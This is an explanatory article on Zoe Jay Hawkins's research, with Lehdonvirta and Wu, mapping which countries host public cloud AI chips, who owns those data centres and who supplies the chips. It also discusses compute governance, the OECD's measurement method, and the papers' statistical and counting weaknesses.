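# Zoe Jay Hawkins on the Geography of AI Compute and Compute Sovereignty

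## Who is Zoe Jay Hawkins, and why study where AI chips are located?

Zoe Jay Hawkins is an Australian technology policy researcher. She is a co-founder and the deputy executive director of the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), a think tank in Canberra, and until October 2025 she was a research associate at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute. In her academic work with Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy at Aalto University in Finland, and Boxi Wu, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, she has mapped which countries host the chips that train and run AI, which companies own them, and which companies make them. The three start from the premise that a government can enforce its rules on AI most easily where the machines are inside its own borders, so whether a country has such machines affects how much say it can have over AI.

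### Career

Hawkins has a bachelor's degree in international and global studies from the University of Sydney and began as an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank. She then worked for the Australian government on foreign policy, innovation and communications, both as a public servant and as a ministerial adviser. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Zoe Jay Hawkins*, she oversaw development of the Online Safety Act 2021, Australia's main law on harmful online material, as adviser to the communications minister. The Conversation's profile, also titled *Zoe Jay Hawkins*, lists her as leading that work, along with a cyber engagement strategy in 2017 and a digital economy strategy in 2018. People usually supply such profiles themselves, and an outsider can hardly separate an adviser's contribution to a law from the minister's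 or the department's.

She then joined Amazon, where she managed digital public policy for 15 of its retail businesses in Australia and New Zealand, according to a conference biography, *Zoe Hawkins*. She also represented the company in international bodies such as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. In September 2022 she started a one-year master's degree at Oxford in the social science of the internet. She focused on content moderation and international relations, but while a student she also joined the institute's project on where AI data centres are and who owns them. Afterwards she became Head of Policy Design at the Tech Policy Design Centre of the Australian National University (ANU), and she returned to Oxford as a research associate from November 2024 to October 2025.

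The ANU centre and TPDi have nearly the same name, but Hawkins co-founded only TPDi. Johanna Weaver, a former litigator and diplomat who had been Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations, founded the ANU centre. Startup Daily, in *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025), dates the founding to 2021, while ANU Reporter, in *ANU invests in national tech policy capability* (2024), reports that a pilot started in September 2022. The university had announced the centre and Weaver's appointment before setting an opening date, which may explain the difference. The university made the centre permanent in February 2024 and decided to close it later that year.

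ANU closed the centre to save money. Capital Brief, in *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite*, put the university's operating deficit at $250 million. The outlet's longer account, *Behind the baffling financial implosion of the ANU*, distinguished a 2024 deficit of over $200 million from the $250 million that the university wanted to cut from its annual budget. Joseph Brookes reported in *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives* that the centre closed in a $55 million round of cuts to innovation funding.

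Weaver, Hawkins and the entrepreneur Sunita Kumar launched TPDi in January 2025 as the centre's independent, not-for-profit successor. Weaver became its chief executive, and Hawkins was at first chief strategy officer.

### Who pays for the work

The Oxford studies count Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is a market leader. It was one of the six providers in the first census, in 2023. Amazon also helps fund TPDi. Startup Daily lists the other early funders as the federal finance and industry departments, Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe, Apple and the Australian Computer Society, a professional body. Microsoft was also one of the six providers.

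The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a German non-profit foundation, paid for the original Oxford project, which ran from April 2023 to March 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure*. In 2024 Lehdonvirta set up the Digital Economic Security Lab, a research group across Aalto and Oxford, with money from the same foundation and the European Research Council, according to the institute's page on the lab.

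The counts leave little room for favouring donors, because the researchers took them from the providers' public websites and customer interfaces, where others can look up the same listings. Choosing what to count takes some judgement, and advising governments on what to build, buy or rent, as TPDi does, takes far more. Weaver argues that drawing on government, industry and philanthropy together prevents "capture by any single group". Mixed funding does protect against one dominant donor, but it protects less well against an interest that several donors share, such as Amazon and Microsoft's interest in selling cloud services.

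### Chips, clouds and regions

AI compute is the specialised computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips suited to AI work. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and another is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train AI systems on them, and the results started the current era of AI.

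Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training means building a model from data, and for a large model it can take thousands of chips wired together in one cluster. Inference means running the finished model for users. Each request needs far less computing than training did, but an operator may run many copies of the model at once. An older chip that is too slow to train a large model may still be good enough for inference, so the researchers recorded which chip models each location had rather than only counting data centres.

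Three types of organisation run accelerators on a large scale. Governments fund scientific supercomputers, most of them not designed for AI training. Companies such as Meta own private clusters, which they use for their own models or rent to another firm. Public cloud providers, the type that Hawkins and her colleagues chose to study, are private companies that rent out computing on demand to many customers. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that "public" is meant here as in "public house", not as in state-owned.

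AWS, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have much of the rest, according to Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025). The industry calls such companies hyperscalers, partly for their size and partly because customers can quickly scale up their use of the companies' machines. Public cloud is a sensible place to start a map because universities, small firms and public agencies can all rent it, many leading AI companies train their models on it, and the providers publish what they offer and where. Owners of private clusters publish much less.

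A provider divides its network into cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, usually named after a nearby city. Customers have to choose the region where their work will run, and not every region has the same chips. When the Oxford project began, Amazon offered one type of rented GPU machine, the P4d, in only seven places: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. A researcher anywhere else who wanted to use one had to send data to one of those seven. Each region is divided into availability zones, with one or more data centres in each. The 2023 census counted regions, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has since adopted the method, now counts zones, as it explains in its methodology note *AI compute*.

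### The argument for governing AI through compute

In *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD gives three reasons why the location of AI chips matters, even though developers can rent chips in other countries over the internet. Services that must respond at once work better when the machines are near the user. Data centres can bring jobs and investment. A government with physical jurisdiction over the machines can enforce standards on them and manage who has access. Hawkins and her colleagues build mainly on the third reason, which is part of a wider body of work on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing capacity it needs.

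AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, which makes them hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control for four reasons. Outsiders can detect it, since thousands of chips in one place draw a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can stop others from using them. Regulators can quantify compute. And a handful of companies control key steps in making the most advanced chips. A government could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, steer computing capacity towards uses it favours, or stop projects that break its rules.

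In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that the companies that run the data centres do the checking. They compare these companies with banks, which must identify their customers and keep records, and with airlines, which must check passengers and sometimes turn them away. A cloud provider could similarly secure AI models against theft, record who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the law. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use this information to tell a large training run from other work and measure how much compute it consumed. Their example was Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order under which cloud providers were to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable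 models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the technical part of their case does not depend on the order.

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors add that every data centre stands in some country, and that all states, even small ones, can enforce their law most readily on their own soil. A state may write laws that apply to machines abroad, but they are hard to enforce and other states may object. Some governments have other means of influence. The United States has jurisdiction over many leading AI developers, and the European Union controls access to a market that developers want to sell in. For a country with neither advantage, data centres on its own territory might be its best means of influencing AI.

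Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that a country whose cloud regions have chips fit for training could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data sets, and a certificate that they comply with local rules, before training begins. For example, a developer might book several thousand chips in a local region. The provider would know who is paying, recognise the booking as a large training run and ask for the certificate. If the developer had none, the provider would refuse the job. If the provider ran the job anyway, the country's courts could take action against it because it has buildings and staff there.

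That chain has a gap. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot currently verify which data a customer is training on without direct access to the customer's code and data. The auditor would therefore have to get the data set from the developer, and the provider could not readily confirm that the developer then trained on it.

A larger difficulty is that customers choose their region, so a developer facing an audit in one country may rent chips in another. Heim and colleagues accept this and write that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it together, since AI work would otherwise move to places with less oversight. Such a rule seems strongest where the developer has a reason to stay, such as being barred from taking its training data abroad. A small country with one or two cloud regions might only lose business if its customers have no such reason.

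Sastry and colleagues list further limits. Some specialised systems could be dangerous but need little compute. Better algorithms and chips let developers reach a given level of ability with less hardware, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Monitoring could expose personal data or trade secrets, and control over compute could put too much power in a few hands. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls from time to time. The 19 authors differ widely on which controls, if any, would be desirable, but they agree that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Its location is therefore worth knowing, even for a reader who doubts that governments should use compute to govern AI.

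### The joint papers

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu have published four joint papers on the subject. The first two use the same October 2023 census of cloud regions.

- December 2023, with the journal version in April 2025: *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*. Why do some countries host mostly American cloud data centres and others mostly Chinese ones? The candidate explanations are trade, pressure from the two powers, and the host governments' own choices.
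- October 2024: *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Where in the world is public cloud AI compute, and which governments could regulate AI through it? The title comes from the paper's division of countries into a Compute North, with chips suited to training, a Compute South, with only weaker AI chips, and a Compute Desert, with none.
- 2025: *AI Compute Sovereignty*, with Hawkins as first author. What does it mean for a country to control its AI compute, and which countries do, if one looks at the location of the data centres, at their owners and at the makers of the chips?
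- October 2025: *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper written with Celine Caira and Lucia Russo. How can the OECD estimate and track, from public information, what AI compute the public cloud offers in each country?

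## Which countries host the chips that train and run AI?

Hawkins and her colleagues counted 30 countries that hosted public cloud chips suited to AI in October 2023, 17 of which had chips powerful enough to train large models. The United States and China had almost half of the locations. The researchers repeated the count at the end of 2024, and the OECD now runs an automated version. These counts show where customers can rent AI chips but not how many chips there are, which matters a great deal when comparing the US with China.

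### The 2023 census

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every cloud region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each region, they noted which of five Nvidia GPUs a customer could rent. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100, then the best chip for training, in 2023. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions Nvidia made for the Chinese market to get around American export controls. The US government soon extended the controls to both, and the researchers found neither for rent in any region.

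The list had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of the five chips. Hong Kong counts as a country because it has a partly separate legal system and the providers list it apart from mainland China. To help interpret the numbers, the researchers interviewed ten people between October 2023 and April 2024, including five researchers, three people from the big cloud providers and two from policy. They found the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better as a source of ideas than as a survey of expert opinion.

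A country's class depends on the best chip available in any of its cloud regions. The Netherlands had four regions, two of them with GPUs. Both offered the A100 and one also offered the H100, so the Netherlands is in the Compute North. Brazil had five regions, but only one had any of the five chips, and that was the V100, which the study classes as an inference chip. Brazil is therefore in the Compute South. Norway had one region and none of the chips, so it is in the Compute Desert, along with every country that had no cloud region.

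| Class | Best chip on offer | Countries, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | United States, China, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Compute South | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
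| Compute Desert | None of the five | All others, including nine with cloud regions: Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

China had more regions with GPUs than the US, 27 to 22, but its chips were older. Eighteen US regions offered the A100 and eight offered the H100. Nine Chinese regions offered the A100, none offered the H100, and most relied on the older V100. The only region outside the US with the H100 was in the Netherlands.

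The classes describe what a government could regulate through the machines on its soil. A country in the North could regulate training, one in the South only the running of finished models, and one in the Desert neither. Hawkins and her co-authors add that a rich country in the Desert can build its own machines or use its diplomatic influence, while a poor one has few options. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents its computing power from outside Africa. Its staff concentrate their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster, according to a 2025 New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, republished by the NZ Herald.

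Ten of the 15 Compute North countries other than the US and China had exactly one region with A100s and none with H100s, so any of the ten would have left the Compute North if one provider had withdrawn one listing. Israel, Italy and Sweden would have gone straight to the Desert because they had no V100s.

The paper's text also departs from its own country table in several places:

- The text gives Latin America five regions with GPUs. The table has six: two in Mexico and one each in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. Five is the number of countries, which probably explains the slip.
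- The text makes the US the only country with more A100 regions than V100 regions. Israel, Italy and Sweden also fit that description, with one A100 region each and no V100s.
- The table's total for the European Union is 34 regions, 11 of them with GPUs. The EU members listed add up to only 29 and nine. The surplus matches the figures for Norway, Switzerland and Turkey exactly, so someone probably added those three by mistake.
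- The text places all lower-middle-income countries in the Compute Desert. The World Bank puts India in that income group, and India had three regions with GPUs, one of them with A100s. The authors themselves name India as the one Compute North country outside the Global North.

None of this changes a country's class. Only the claim about income is worth correcting, because India, with about 1.4 billion people, is an exception to it. The link between poverty and the Desert otherwise holds.

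### Why the newest chips are in few places

Export controls best explain the Chinese part of the pattern. The US bars sales of the A100 and H100 to China but not of the V100, and Chinese providers had bought some A100s before the ban. Russia and Iran, both under Western sanctions, had no AI chips from any of the six providers. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips would end up in private clusters, because a public cloud that advertised them would risk its other business with Nvidia. Export controls don't explain the whole pattern, because Switzerland and Taiwan were free to buy the newer chips, yet providers there offered only the V100.

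For the rest of the world, Hawkins and her coauthors consider two main explanations, which lead to different forecasts. One is that new chips spread slowly. Nvidia's distribution network is strongest in the United States, so new chips reach American regions first. In that case the gap should narrow with time, especially if rival chipmakers catch up.

The other explanation is early demand combined with economies of scale. Few customers train very large models, so a provider does better with a few huge sites than with many medium-sized ones. The first big group of these customers was in the US, so providers built there. Developers in other countries could usually send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance, so providers could meet growing demand abroad without installing chips there. If this explanation is right, the concentration will last, as it has in many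 other industries.

Providers have a reason to put cheaper chips for inference in many countries, because this places them near users and reduces the cost of moving data. That would spread older chips more widely than new ones, and the census found this pattern, with the V100 available in 27 countries, the A100 in 17 and the H100 in two. Local rules can also lead providers to put training chips in more countries. Japan, the UK and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, and one interviewee said that some European organisations needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe.

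The number of countries with training chips had risen from 17 to 24 by the end of 2024, but that increase does not show whether the gap between countries is closing. The OECD still sets the threshold for training chips at the A100, which dates from 2020, so a country can join the top class with that chip while American regions install its successors. A better test would be how many years each country takes to get a new generation of chips, which the published counts do not report.

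Electricity has also become a more prominent explanation for where AI chips are located than it was in the 2024 paper. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the New York Times that the company chooses sites mainly based on market need, electricity and skilled labour, and that many places in Africa lack reliable power. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) links the locations of new AI data centres to energy supply, government policy and network connections. It puts over 90% of the leading firms' projected capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific. These regions are too large for the figure to show much about individual countries, but it gives no sign of a shift towards Africa or South America.

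### The later counts

For *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues repeated the census with nine providers, the original six plus the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 with chips for training and nine with chips for inference only. The US had 26 of the regions, China had 22 and the EU countries together had 27.

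The New York Times article gives 32 countries instead of 33. It clearly draws on the same data, because its 87 American-run, 39 Chinese-run and six European-run hubs add up to 132. Neither article explains the difference. The reporters may have counted Hong Kong as part of China, or they may have worked from an earlier draft.

The 2025 figures are mostly unsafe to compare with those of 2023, because the later census covers more providers and includes accelerators from makers other than Nvidia. The EU went from nine regions with AI chips to 27. European firms run only six of the hubs worldwide, so the added providers can account for at most six of the EU's 18 additional regions. The rest must come from new equipment or from chips that the first census did not count, and the totals do not separate the two.

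China's fall from 27 to 22 is odder, because all six original providers stayed in the count. Either the providers withdrew chips or the researchers changed what qualified. The same doubt applies to South America, where Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a V100 region in 2023, but the 2025 paper, as ITPro quotes it, finds AI compute only in Brazil.

The OECD working paper of October 2025 turned the method into a routine that governments can use with few resources. The OECD's summary, *The geography of AI compute*, reports that in the 2023 pilot 13 OECD members hosted chips for training, another four hosted chips for deployment only, and the rest, more than half, hosted none. The summary's figure of 101 regions in OECD countries counts all cloud regions, with or without AI chips, and matches the worldwide number of GPU regions only by coincidence.

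Since then the OECD has automated the work. Its software queries the providers' interfaces directly and records what each availability zone offers, so a region with three zones now counts three times. The results appear as interactive data on the OECD's website, mainly as the share of each country's zones that falls into each of four tiers. A zone takes the tier of its best chip:

- Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adjust a finished model with further data) and run them.
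- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models.
- Tier 3 chips can only run them.
- Tier 4 chips are of no use for AI.

| | 2023 census | 2025 census | OECD live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of data | October 2023 | End of 2024 | Updated regularly |
| Providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | The same six plus Exoscale, Hetzner, OVHcloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Exoscale |
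| Unit | Cloud region | Cloud region | Availability zone |
| Chips | Five Nvidia GPUs | Accelerators from several makers | All chips listed, in four tiers |

The tiers include Google's TPUs and other custom chips, which the first census left out for practical reasons. The V100 marked a country as fit only for inference in 2023 but is now in Tier 2, so Brazil's one GPU region would rank higher today with the same hardware. Tier 1 ranges from the A100 to Nvidia's B300, which is several times as powerful. Huawei, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave won't be included until a later update. Leaving out Huawei lowers the figures for China and any other country where it rents out AI chips. The OECD advises caution in comparing different versions of the data.

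### Counting places instead of chips

Every version of the count gives a region with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as one with tens of thousands. Hawkins and her co-authors recognized this weakness and asked their ten interviewees about it. They were told that some regions have so few GPUs that only a handful of customers can use them at once, or that training a large model would take too long. Providers keep the quantities secret, and none of the interviewees could or would give a number. But they generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more chips of any given type than a region elsewhere. Hawkins and her co-authors concluded that adding quantities would not overturn the main patterns and would "more likely amplify them".

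Later estimates of capacity mostly support them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that in May 2025 the US had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, though the two countries look nearly equal on a map of cloud regions. Even a count of buildings shows a wider gap than a count of regions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the US, more than ten times as many as in any other country (Stanford HAI, 2026).

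In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) worked out the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings, since the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, about 286 megawatts in total, and three of them appeared to be running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B were inside.

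A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. The Horinger estimate depends on a series of assumptions, including a four-month lag between a chip's sale and its use, but even at the top of the range the site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

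The 2024 paper described the US as ahead in chip quality and China as trying to compensate with quantity. These figures count against that reading. China's larger number of regions, 27 against 22, is weak evidence of quantity because it doesn't measure computing power, and by Epoch AI's estimate China was far behind in total performance too. China may have been closer in 2023, since export controls tightened between the two dates.

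A public cloud census also leaves out private and state-owned machines that are not rented out. Colossus 2 would add nothing to the American total if SpaceX did not rent it out on demand. The error is larger for small countries. Norway is in the Compute Desert, yet Epoch AI's estimate of computing power by country ranked it just behind the US, China and the EU, according to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. Norway also requires data centre operators to register with the government and describe their capabilities and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and his co-authors themselves point out. It therefore already uses its territory to oversee data centres, which one would not expect a country in the Compute Desert to be able to do.

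Finland is in the Desert too, although it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs made by AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. The label accurately describes what the six providers offered in these countries, but it is misleading about how much AI hardware is there.

It is hard to say how much AI compute the census leaves out worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. The census includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not the chips they keep for themselves or for a partner. It also omits Meta's private clusters and Oracle's cloud. Because it covers only nine large providers, it leaves out small local ones such as Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, which planned to open one of Africa's most advanced AI data centres in 2025.

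Methods that count chips also have gaps. Epoch AI's database of individual sites, which uses satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026. Large sites are the easiest to see from above, so the database is probably weakest in the countries where Hawkins and her colleagues found only one or two small cloud regions. Epoch AI also estimates how chips are distributed among countries from customs and production data, which can show that a country has chips but not who may use them. The cloud listings are still more useful to a university in Peru that wants to rent a GPU in its own country, while the capacity estimates are much better for assessing the balance of power between the US and China.

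### How the press reported the maps

TIME, which saw the 2024 paper before publication, reported that the census left out government machines, companies' private chips and chips other than GPUs, and that it counted regions rather than chips. The article added that the lack of H100 listings in China did not mean that China had no H100s, and mentioned reports of smuggling. Lehdonvirta told the magazine that "North" and "South" were only an analogy, meant to draw attention to global divisions.

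The 2025 census found that nine companies rented out AI chips in 32 or 33 countries, but news coverage was less precise. The New York Times explained that the researchers had sampled nine providers and not every data centre, but it also wrote that only 32 countries have these large facilities. The Decoder repeated that only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres, and TechRepublic's *Global Divide* put the claim in its headline.

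OODA Loop, a technology news site, summarised the OECD's 2025 paper as showing that the US and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. That was their share in October 2023, when they hosted 49 of 101. At the end of 2024 they hosted 48 of 132, or 36%. The two counts cover different providers and chips, so the drop doesn't establish that the US and China lost ground.

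## Who controls the AI compute on a country's territory?

In most countries that have AI compute, foreign companies own the data centres and American companies supplied the AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins and colleagues, therefore splits compute sovereignty, a country's control over its AI compute, into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip suppliers come from. A country can do well at one level and badly at another, so whether it counts as sovereign depends on which level its government cares about.

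### Location, ownership and chips

Ownership matters because a company has to obey its home government as well as the government where its machines are located. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American authorities can demand data that US companies hold, even in a data centre abroad. Legal scholars think China's National Intelligence Law has a comparable effect on Chinese companies. Either government could also order its companies to stop serving a sanctioned customer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider a complete and lasting loss of cloud access very unlikely. To illustrate the damage it could do, they describe a brief accidental failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia, which stopped banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras.

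American and Chinese companies own nearly all the AI compute in the researchers' census. At the end of 2024, US companies ran almost two-thirds of the AI hubs (cloud regions with AI chips), and European companies ran only six. The EU had 27 hubs on its territory, so foreign firms must have run at least 21 of them. Hawkins and her co-authors give the highest rating at this level only to countries where a domestically owned provider runs data centres. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries qualified, according to ITPro, partly because the census covers only large providers.

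The supply of chips is even more concentrated, with most of the chips in the hubs coming from Nvidia. Chinese companies ran 19 hubs outside China, and 16 of those used Nvidia chips, according to the New York Times article in the NZ Herald.

Three governments had some control over AI compute in Malaysia. In October 2023, the country was in the Compute South because its chips were fit only for running models. Chinese companies owned all of its hyperscale data centres, and the chips were American. The Malaysian government had legal authority over the buildings, the Chinese government had authority over their owners, and the US government could decide whether those owners got newer chips.

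Taiwan was in the Compute South too, but American companies owned all of its hyperscale data centres. Nvidia is also American, so Taiwan had no control at either of the other levels. Yet factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of these chips. The framework records the nationality of the company that sells the chips, not the one that manufactures them, so it leaves out what may be Taiwan's main source of influence. It also makes the US look more self-sufficient than it is.

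China has plenty of AI compute on its territory, and Chinese companies run most of it. The country still depended partly on Nvidia for chips, although Huawei and others make their own accelerators. Cases like this are why Ranjan and Hawkins (2025) discussed sovereignty in layers in *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*, a Carnegie India podcast. Their point, according to the episode notes, is that a binary view of sovereignty is misleading.

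### Why some countries host American clouds and others Chinese ones

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* examines the causes of the ownership pattern. The term "weaponised interdependence" comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it to spy on other countries or cut them off. Their theory dealt mainly with American hubs. Chinese companies now offer an alternative, so Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked what determines whose hubs a country depends on.

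In October 2023 the six big providers had 316 availability zones in 37 countries outside the US and mainland China. American companies owned 219 and Chinese companies owned 97. These figures cover all cloud computing, with or without AI chips, so they are only indirect evidence about AI compute.

The researchers compared three explanations. One is that cloud providers follow trade, building where there is demand and where exporters from their home country need computing. Another is that the US and China push their own clouds on other countries and try to keep each other's out. The third is that host governments choose the side they trust, through investment screening, subsidies and rules on what public agencies may buy.

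Pressure from the powers and choice by the hosts both predict that countries will host their allies' clouds, but the two explanations can differ over adversaries. A host government free to choose would avoid an adversary's cloud, while a power seeking influence might push its cloud into a country it is also threatening. The Chinese government, for example, sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while Chinese and Philippine ships were clashing over disputed waters.

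To compare the explanations, the researchers used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of an either-or outcome change with other factors. The outcome was whether a zone belonged to an American or a Chinese provider. They measured four things about each host country:

- Its imports from the US relative to its imports from China.
- Its exports to the US relative to its exports to China.
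- Its security cooperation, scored 1 for NATO members and countries that the US designates as major allies, −1 for Hong Kong and for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, and 0 for the rest.
- Its conflicts, scored 1 if it had been on the opposite side from the US in a militarised dispute since 1990, −1 if it had been on the opposite side from China, and 0 if neither.

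Their preferred version, Model 3, uses all four factors. When every factor is at its average, the logarithm of the odds that a zone is American is 0.86, which means odds of about 2.4 to 1 and a probability of 70%. A country with average relative imports imports about three-quarters as much from the US as from China, and a country one standard deviation higher imports nearly twice as much from the US. The coefficient for relative imports is 0.38, so that difference raises the log-odds to 1.24, which means odds of about 3.5 to 1 and a probability of 78%.

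By the same calculation, with the other factors at their averages, a zone has about an 83% chance of being American if the country has had a military dispute with China, 50% if it has had one with the US, and 69% if it has had neither. Alliances make a smaller difference, with the chance at about 75% in a formal US ally and 64% in a country that belongs to neither camp. Exports have no discernible effect.

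Individual countries fit these results. Malaysia and Thailand import far more from China than from the US, and they had only Chinese cloud zones. Switzerland, which is neutral, imports more from the US and had only American zones. Taiwan also had only American zones, although it imports much more from China and trade alone would predict Chinese ones.

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors conclude that trade and the choices of host governments explain the pattern better than pressure from the two powers does. They argue that a government can block foreign investment in its territory. Blocking investment was of little use when the only alternative to American networks was to disconnect, but now a government can turn down one power's companies and still use the other's.

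The result on conflict supports this less strongly than it may seem to. The regression uses data on who owns the zones, not on who made the decision. A Chinese provider might stay out of Taiwan because it expects to find few customers there, or because it fears that the government will later shut it down. Only the second reason has much to do with government choice. There are also clear cases of pressure. The New York Times reports that an Emirati company, in a deal with the Biden administration, agreed to shut out Chinese technology to get Nvidia's and Microsoft's. The researchers themselves say that rivalry may have become more important in recent years, which data from 2023 alone can't show.

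The statistical results are fragile too. The 316 zones are in only 37 countries, and all four factors vary only between countries. Model 3 treats zones in the same country as independent, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are. In Model 4, which allows for unexplained differences between countries, the effects of imports, cooperation and conflict keep their direction and are of similar size, but are no longer statistically significant.

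The authors prefer Model 3 because they have few countries for a model as complex as Model 4 and because the data violate one of Model 4's assumptions. But Model 4 fits better even after a penalty for its complexity. Model 3 also appears to fit poorly. Its residual deviance, a measure of misfit, is 110, but should be near 32 in a well-fitting model of this type. A standard rough correction would nearly double the margins of error, and again none of the effects would be significant. The study is therefore better evidence that security and trade both plausibly matter than of how much each matters.

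### The criticism that the 2024 map ignores ownership

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier maps of AI infrastructure, including *Compute North vs. Compute South*, for considering only territory. International law also lets a state claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. A government can therefore have a legal basis, which the paper calls a "jurisdictional hook", for making demands about a data centre in another country if one of its own companies operates it.

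To estimate how common this is, they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 countries outside the US. The list includes both planned and finished projects and ends in the third quarter of 2024. They recorded each project's operator and cost, and used cost as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
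| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

For projects with reported AI uses, the American share rose to 27% of projects and 56% of value. US companies had about 75% of the total value when projects without a known operator are excluded.

The criticism is a fair one of the 2024 paper, which explicitly mapped compute by territory. But that paper also identified ownership as the next question. Both the regression study and *AI Compute Sovereignty* address ownership directly, and Richardson and colleagues cite neither.

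Their data are more useful for extending the Oxford work than for correcting it. American operators account for 18% of the listed projects and Chinese operators for 8%, almost the same ratio as 219 zones to 97. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Chinese figure includes projects inside China. By value, though, the ratio is nearly ten to one. If cost is even a rough guide to computing power, counting zones greatly understates how much of the world's compute American companies control.

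Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim authority over 76% of the world's compute. They start with the 54% that is in the US and add 48% of the 46% that is elsewhere. The estimate is loose because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, while the 48% comes from a broader sample that probably misses many Chinese projects. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the host government may claim authority over the same building and the company may resist.

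### What governments can do about it

A government that wants more AI compute on its territory can invite foreign companies to build there. Hawkins and her co-authors think this can make a country's supply more secure, but data centres also use energy, water and land, and much of the burden falls on people who live nearby. In the six largest data centre markets of Southeast Asia, coal and gas supply about 70% of electricity, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026), and Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026. Inviting foreign companies also doesn't reduce foreign ownership.

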